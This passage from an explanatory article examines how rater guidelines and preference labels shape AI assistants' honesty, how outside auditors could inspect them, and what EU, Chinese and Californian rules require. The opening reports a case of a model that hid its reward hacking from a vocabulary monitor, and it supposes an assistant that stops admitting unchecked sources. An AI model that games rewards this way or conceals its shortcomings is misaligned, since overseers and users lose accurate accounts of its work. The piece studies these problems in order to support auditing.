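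If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Hacks the model did not discuss rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was hacking more.

Google's result was about reasoning rather than answers to users, but an assistant could learn the same habit from an honesty rubric. Suppose a judge takes off points whenever an assistant admits that it didn't check a source. The assistant can avoid the penalty by checking the source or by no longer admitting that it didn't, and the second is easier. A safer rubric item would reward the admission and separately penalise the missing check, provided the judge can see whether the assistant checked.

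### Who sets the priorities?

The wording of guidelines probably matters more when models do the rating. A human rater may forget a line, disagree with it or never read it, and when raters interpret a line differently, their differences partly cancel out. A single model applies roughly the same interpretation to every answer, so its interpretation of an ambiguous phrase can become a consistent policy that nobody chose. Switching to another model could change that policy even if the guidelines stay the same.

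An AI judge's training data may include human preference labels, so the old annotation guidelines behind those labels can still influence how the judge applies words like "helpful" or "honest".

AI judges give companies a cheap way to test their guidelines. A company can change one line, have the judge rescore the same answers overnight, and see which verdicts change. The same test with human raters means recruiting and paying two groups. But the judge can't settle how many points a wrong answer should lose, or whether keeping a café owner in a good mood matters more than warning them about the rent, so someone at the company still has to decide that and write it down.

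## How could annotation guidelines be audited?

Companies write down their instructions to raters, so an outside auditor with enough access could read them. The auditor could also use the preference labels to infer roughly which rules the raters followed. The finished model shows only how the assistant behaves.

### Reading the documents

An auditor should ask for the main guideline and any other document with rules that affect ratings. These can include the staffing firm's own guide, the spreadsheet of rulings on hard cases, the answer key for hidden test questions, and the prompts and rubrics for model judges. The company should also say whether it used each document for training or only for evaluation, because OpenAI ranked truthfulness differently in training and evaluation for InstructGPT.

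The priority rule, which tells raters which quality to put first when two conflict, needs the closest reading. "Answers should be accurate and warm" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't help a rater choose between an accurate answer and a warm one. An auditor can then look for five more specific clauses. The sample wordings in this table are invented.

| Clause | What to check | Wording that would protect honesty |
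|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking effort | May raters rely on what they already know? | "Look up any claim that affects your choice." |
| Credit for "I don't know" | Does it score above a wrong answer? | "Rank an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer." |
| Correcting users | Do the tone rules exempt corrections? | "A polite correction is not preachy." |
| Unfamiliar topics | Can raters skip a task without losing pay? | "Skip it if you can't judge the facts. We will pay for your time." |
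| Unrequested bad news | Does a useful warning count as off topic? | "Reward a warning that the user would want." |

Deadlines and pay can override even a good clause, so an auditor needs those terms too.

Auditors could count how often each kind of answer wins in a guideline's worked examples, because people tend to copy patterns in the examples they see. If the more confident answer wins in 19 of 20 examples, raters may learn to reward confidence even if the written instructions describe doubt as a virtue.

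The version history shows which rules applied when raters produced a set of labels. It also lets an auditor check whether a change had any effect. Suppose that in March a company deleted a line about rewarding humility. The auditor could compare how often raters chose hedged answers in February and April. The assistant that wrote the answers may have changed over the same weeks, so it would be better to have new raters judge the same answers under both versions of the guidelines.

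The last document check compares the private guidelines with the public behaviour specification. For each public rule on honesty, an auditor can mark whether the guidelines match, contradict or omit it. Omissions are the hardest to judge. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, suggests looking elsewhere for evidence of a company's intentions. If a company tests its models for sycophancy, it presumably doesn't want them to be sycophantic, so a specification that never mentions sycophancy is probably incomplete. An auditor can apply the same reasoning to rater guidelines.

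Checking every conflict between rules would take too long. Chan notes that OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 30 principles, and even 30 form 435 pairs. An auditor interested in honesty could start with the few pairs that involve it, such as honesty against warmth or against a user's request for brevity. Two groups could then judge the same hard cases, one using only the public specification and the other only the private guideline. Frequent disagreement between the groups would suggest that the two documents don't match. Each group would need several people to rule out personal differences.

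Public documents also don't always show which texts a company used in training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention Constitutional AI but emphasised reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. An auditor would have to ask Anthropic what instructions those humans and AI models received.

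### Working backwards from the labels

Raters don't always follow their guidelines, so an auditor should also examine their choices. If the auditor has a list of suspected biases, a regression like the one Sharma and colleagues ran on 23 features is enough to test for them. Two newer methods search for rules that are not on the list.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run Constitutional AI in reverse. They start with the labels and look for a short list of principles that would let an AI model reproduce them:

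1. A language model looks at two answers and the rater's choice, then proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs and records whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither.
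5. The software ranks the principles by how many choices they predict correctly minus how many they get wrong, and keeps the top few. By default, it discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs.

The researchers then give the list to a model judge and count how often it makes the same choices as the raters.

They first tried this on labels they had made from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The judge matched these labels better with the recovered principles than without them. For a harder test, they reversed every label in a set of human preferences from the AlpacaEval dataset. Using 65 pairs, GPT-4o found principles that let it match 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without them.

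The principles didn't clearly improve the judge's predictions of the original labels, because its choices already matched most of the raters'. In an honesty audit, a model judge tends to choose truthful answers anyway, so its success in predicting the labels wouldn't show that raters had followed a rule about truth. The method is better at exposing an unusual rule, such as one that rewards confidence in wrong answers.

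Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases. For each principle, the table shows how often human raters chose the answer that fitted it, counting only the pairs where the principle applied. Chatbot Arena is the public voting site, and PRISM is the dataset of ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined.

| The answer… | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a definitive stance without nuance | 57.1% | 49.1% |
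| Is too general and vague | 26.8% | 26.1% |
| Puts neutrality above information | 40.8% | 58.0% |
| Is too long | 57.1% | 57.7% |

Arena's voters tended to prefer definitive answers, while PRISM's raters had almost no preference. This may be because PRISM's organisers encouraged raters to discuss contentious topics such as abortion and religion. Both groups disliked vagueness, so a company that wants its assistant to admit doubt should probably have it do so precisely.

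The 10% cutoff could exclude rules about candour. In AlpacaEval, the principle about neutrality applied to only 2.2% of pairs, and a rule about volunteering bad news might apply to even fewer. An auditor should lower the cutoff or select pairs in which one answer contains a warning and the other doesn't.

### What's In My Human Feedback?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for patterns in the answers before they consider the labels. Their method has three steps:

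1. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the description on other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions don't fit.
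3. A regression of the kind Sharma and colleagues used estimates how each feature affects the raters' choices. It includes the difference in length as an extra term, because people often prefer longer answers.

The first two steps use no labels, so an auditor can run them before rating begins. They show which differences raters can judge. If no pair has one answer that mentions the café's missing rent and one that doesn't, an assistant can't learn from the labels to mention it, whatever the guideline requires.

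Raters given the same instruction can face quite different choices, depending on the answers they are shown. PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately diverse answers, which differed more in content.

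Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The table shows some results relevant to honesty. The last column shows how many percentage points more or less likely an answer was to win when it had the feature than when the other answer had it.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
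| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |

A 14-point drop corresponds to winning about 43% of comparisons and losing 57%. In the idealised version of RLHF with β = 0.1, that win rate would cut the share of such answers from 50% to about 6%. Anthropic had told its crowd workers to reward only honest replies, so the labels seem to have discouraged a kind of honesty that the instructions could have protected.

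However, the feature combines expressing uncertainty ("I don't know when that shop closes") with deflecting ("Why do you want to know?"), and raters may have disliked only the deflection. An auditor would need to read the examples and separate the two before concluding that raters penalized uncertainty.

A pattern in the ratings can also reflect the questions people asked. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts.

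The method is also weakest on truthfulness, which matters most in an honesty audit. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results show little about it. Across five datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices. On Anthropic's data they achieved only 30%, so most of what the reward model had learned from those labels remained unexplained.

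Movva and colleagues compared their own method with an older one, Inverse Constitutional AI. They found that 43 of their method's 50 features were statistically significant predictors, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method also missed Arena voters' strong preference for answers that comply with harmful requests. However, its principles were broader, and each method found some patterns that the other didn't, so an auditor could reasonably use both.

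Finding a bad pattern in the labels can help a company fix it. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Arena labels in which voters had rejected a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected labels got 46.2% of a safety test right, up from 8.9%, with no clear loss elsewhere. Labels on answers that express doubt would be harder to correct, because someone would have to decide which hedged answers voters should have preferred.

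Neither method recovers the guideline. Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles may explain the same labels equally well, and that raters may not have had any of them in mind. An auditor who also has the official guideline can run a more useful check by giving it to a model judge and comparing the judge's choices with the raters'. If a recovered list predicts the labels much better than the official guideline, raters probably weren't following the guideline.

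The labels should come with anonymous rater IDs, dates and guideline versions. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend randomising the order of the answers, which helps reveal raters who pick whichever answer comes first. Most of these checks are impossible if a company keeps only the majority verdict on each pair.

### Testing the model alone

Anyone who can use an assistant can test its behaviour. An auditor can ask a factual question with and without stating a mistaken belief about the answer, submit business plans with obvious gaps, or ask questions that nobody can answer. The tests should also include simple factual questions, because otherwise an assistant that hedges on everything would do well.

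These tests can show that an assistant is dishonest in some situations, but not why. Suppose an assistant admits doubt in 20% of the cases where it should. Very different training histories can lead to that figure in the idealised version of RLHF with β = 0.1.

| How often the starting model admitted doubt | Labels favouring admitted doubt | How often the final assistant admits doubt |
|---|---|---|
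| 50% | 46.5% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 5% | 53.9% | 20% |

Raters made the assistant less candid in the first row and more candid in the last. If the company in the last row responded by rewriting its guideline, it might remove the one thing that was helping. An auditor who sees only the final column can't tell these companies apart.

Auditors could narrow down the source of a behavior by comparing the model with a copy from before preference training. Yang and colleagues used such copies to show that much of the sycophancy in small open models came from earlier stages. But even if a behavior clearly changed during preference training, auditors would need an experiment to separate the effects of the guideline, the raters' own tastes, their deadlines and the choice of answers.

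### The missing experiment

The experiment would begin by randomly assigning raters to one of two guidelines that differ in a single line. One group might read "Prefer the answer that is more useful to the user." The other would read the same sentence plus "A useful answer mentions serious problems that the user has overlooked." To make the two guidelines equally long, the first group could get an extra, unrelated line, such as one about spelling.

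Both groups would judge the same pairs of answers, under the same deadline and for the same pay. In each pair, one answer would be candid and the other would leave out a warning or an expression of doubt. The two answers would be as similar as possible in length and style. The main result would be how often each group chose the candid answer.

Small differences require many judgements. For a simple comparison of two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is

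n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the wording has no effect. The 0.84 sets the study's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, at 80%. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560. A slightly more exact version gives 1,565, so a study needs about 1,570 independent judgements per group.

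| Share choosing the candid answer | Judgements needed per group | Candid answer's final share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 52% | About 9,800 | 50% → 69% |
| 50% → 55% | About 1,570 | 50% → 88% |
| 50% → 60% | About 390 | 50% → 98% |

The 2-point shift in the first row could noticeably change an assistant, but a study with 1,570 judgements per group would usually miss it. A null result from a small study therefore wouldn't show that wording is harmless.

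One person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so they are not fully independent. The correction for raters who share working conditions applies here too, with each rater's judgements treated as one cluster. If each rater judges 20 pairs and the correlation is 0.1, the study needs 2.9 times as many judgements, or about 4,550 per group from 228 raters. If each rater judged 100 pairs instead, each group would still need about 172 raters. At 70 cents a judgement, the version with 20 pairs would cost about $6,400 in wages for both groups combined, which is very little for a company that trains assistants.

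In the second stage, researchers would train one assistant on each group's labels, starting from the same model with the same settings. This might take many more labels than the first stage. They should also repeat the training several times for each guideline, because two training runs can differ by chance. Asking a single pair of assistants thousands of questions wouldn't show how much of the difference was due to chance.

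The finished assistants would then answer new questions, including some on subjects that no rater saw. If both the labels and the assistants differed, that would be direct evidence that a line in a guideline can change an assistant's honesty. If only the labels differed, training would have removed the effect. If the labels were the same, the company would do better to examine its deadlines or its choice of raters.

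University researchers could run all of this on a small open model, though the result might not hold for a leading company's larger model and more complicated training. A company could run it on its own system and add a third group with a longer deadline, to learn whether an extra line of text helps more or less than extra time.

### What does the law require?

An outside auditor can't demand any of this without a right of access, and current laws give the public very little access. EU rules cover training data in some detail, but not what companies tell raters. *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must prepare. According to a copy on the website of DATUREX, a German data protection firm, this documentation includes what the model "is designed to optimise for" and how the provider obtained and selected its data.

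The EU's voluntary code of practice puts these duties into a form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. It includes a request for the "methods and resources used to annotate data", but not for the guidelines themselves. The recommended length is 300 words, which must also cover how the company obtained its data and how it generated any synthetic data. Another box, of about 200 words, is for how and why the company made its key design choices. A company could use that box to explain why it ranked helpfulness above truthfulness, but the form has no specific question about this.

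The form's sample entry describes a model trained on human preferences to align it with human values and make it more useful, but omits which values the company told raters to apply. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can see the annotation entry only if the AI Office requests it, and the request must state its legal basis and purpose. Companies that build products on the model get less information under the European Commission's *Annex 12*, which covers the type and source of the data and how the provider curated it.

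The code sets further requirements for providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which include those trained with the most computing power. Under Measure 7.1, signatories must give the AI Office a specification of how they intend the model to behave, including its principles, how it should prioritise them, and topics it should refuse. Chan argues that this covers only behaviour with a significant bearing on systemic risk. If so, a company would probably have to explain how it ranks honesty against withholding dangerous information, but not whether the assistant should tell a café owner about the rent.

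Companies can decline to sign the code, but Chan notes that they must then explain how they otherwise comply with the law. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it is unlikely to have much time to read rater guidelines line by line. The EU also amended the act in June 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the change as a simplification that keeps the main provisions.

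China regulates annotation much more directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear, specific and workable annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of their work. Regulators who inspect a provider can require it to explain those rules. GB/T 45674-2025, a national standard on the security of generative AI data annotation, took effect in November 2025. It covers annotation tools, rules, staff and checks, and is recommended rather than compulsory.

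A provider can meet its duty to write clear rules even if those rules don't promote honesty. Under the Chinese measures, providers should make content more accurate, but it must also uphold "core socialist values". An annotator could follow a clear rule and still reward an evasive answer to a politically sensitive question. The regulator can read that rule, but the provider doesn't have to show it to users.

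Since January 2026, California's training-data law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a summary of their training data on their websites. For labelled data, the summary must describe the types of labels. Developers could apparently write "human ratings of helpfulness" without publishing the instructions that defined "helpful".

| Rules | What they ask about annotation | Who can see the answer |
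|---|---|---|
| EU code, documentation form | Methods and resources | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU code, Measure 7.1 | Nothing directly, but intended principles and priorities | AI Office |
| China, Interim Measures | Clear rules, training and sample checks | Regulators |
| California, AB 2013 | Types of labels | Everyone |

None of these rules gives the public a right to read the guidelines. The smallest useful change in Europe would be to attach the guidelines and their version history to the form, which would take a company less effort than writing the 300 words.

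### Google's search guidelines

Google has already published rater guidelines for another product, its search engine. It employs thousands of people to judge search results, and for years copies of their instructions leaked to website owners and marketers. Google released a shortened version in 2013 and the full document, about 160 pages long, in November 2015. It has published new versions since then.

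Google's search guidelines are detailed enough to audit. They explain, with many worked examples, how to judge whether a page is trustworthy and whether a result meets the user's needs. They set higher standards for pages that could affect someone's health, finances or safety, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics. A reader can therefore check how Google wants raters to treat an inaccurate medical page, but nobody outside the company can check how it wants them to treat an inaccurate medical answer from Gemini unless those guidelines leak.

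Google still runs its search engine after publishing its rater guidelines, even though website owners have a strong financial reason to exploit them. Some have added author biographies and lists of credentials, hoping to look more trustworthy to Google. This is a real but modest drawback, because Google says raters' scores help it evaluate changes to its search engine and don't directly set any page's rank.

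The precedent has limits. A search rater judges pages that other people wrote, while an assistant's rater helps shape what the company's own product writes. Guidelines for assistants may therefore reveal more about future products. They also matter more to users, who usually see one answer instead of a page of competing results.

### Should companies publish their guidelines?

The argument for publishing guidelines is that users can't properly judge an assistant's advice without knowing what its maker rewarded. A café owner who knew that raters had marked down unrequested warnings could ask the assistant, "What have I left out?" Willison wants AI companies to be more open about such decisions, though he understood why Meta kept its chatbot standards confidential. Outside readers can also find mistakes. Meta removed passages about romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them.

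Companies can object that guidelines are trade secrets, since good instructions take months of work and a competitor could copy them. But thousands of contractors have already read them, often through staffing firms that also work for competitors, so secrecy probably keeps the guidelines from users more effectively than from rivals. A company could give auditors confidential access to the commercially sensitive parts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a model for this, since it requires anyone who receives a company's documentation to protect its trade secrets and store the information securely.

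If an auditor reads the guidelines in confidence, users still have to rely on the auditor's summary. The auditor could reduce this problem by publishing short answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether raters should rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer and whether they can skip unfamiliar topics. Those answers would reveal little that a competitor could use.

Gaming is a more serious objection for some parts of a guideline than for others. Users could study the exact boundary of a refusal rule to get around it, and raters could memorise the answers to hidden test questions. The company could withhold test questions until it stops using them. A rule to check facts or reward corrections seems harder to exploit.

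The same distinction helps with dangerous material. A safety guideline may contain realistic requests for weapons or abuse, and publishing them could cause harm. The company could publish the rules without these examples and note how many passages it removed and why. An auditor who had seen the full text could confirm that no removed passage changed the priorities on honesty.

The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure rules lead companies to write documents for show, and some research supports it. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* that authors often give vague answers on conference forms about their data, and that these checks risk becoming formalities. Of the four earlier documentation schemes they compared with their own, only one covered guidelines for annotators. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review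 of 37 such schemes and 22 studies of their use, found that people often lacked the incentives and resources to document their work well.

A company that had to publish its guideline could move the real rules into chat messages or calls with team leaders, so an auditor should ask for those messages and talk to raters privately. A company could also publish a cryptographic hash of each version of its guideline, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The hash wouldn't reveal the contents, but it would let an auditor confirm years later that the document hadn't been rewritten for the audit.

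The best way to audit an annotation guideline is to have new raters apply it. An auditor could give them the official version and have them judge a sample of the company's old comparisons under the original deadline. Some disagreement would be normal, so a second new group should judge the same sample to measure how much. If the two groups agree with each other on when to reward an answer for admitting doubt, but not with the company's labels, the original raters were probably working from different instructions.
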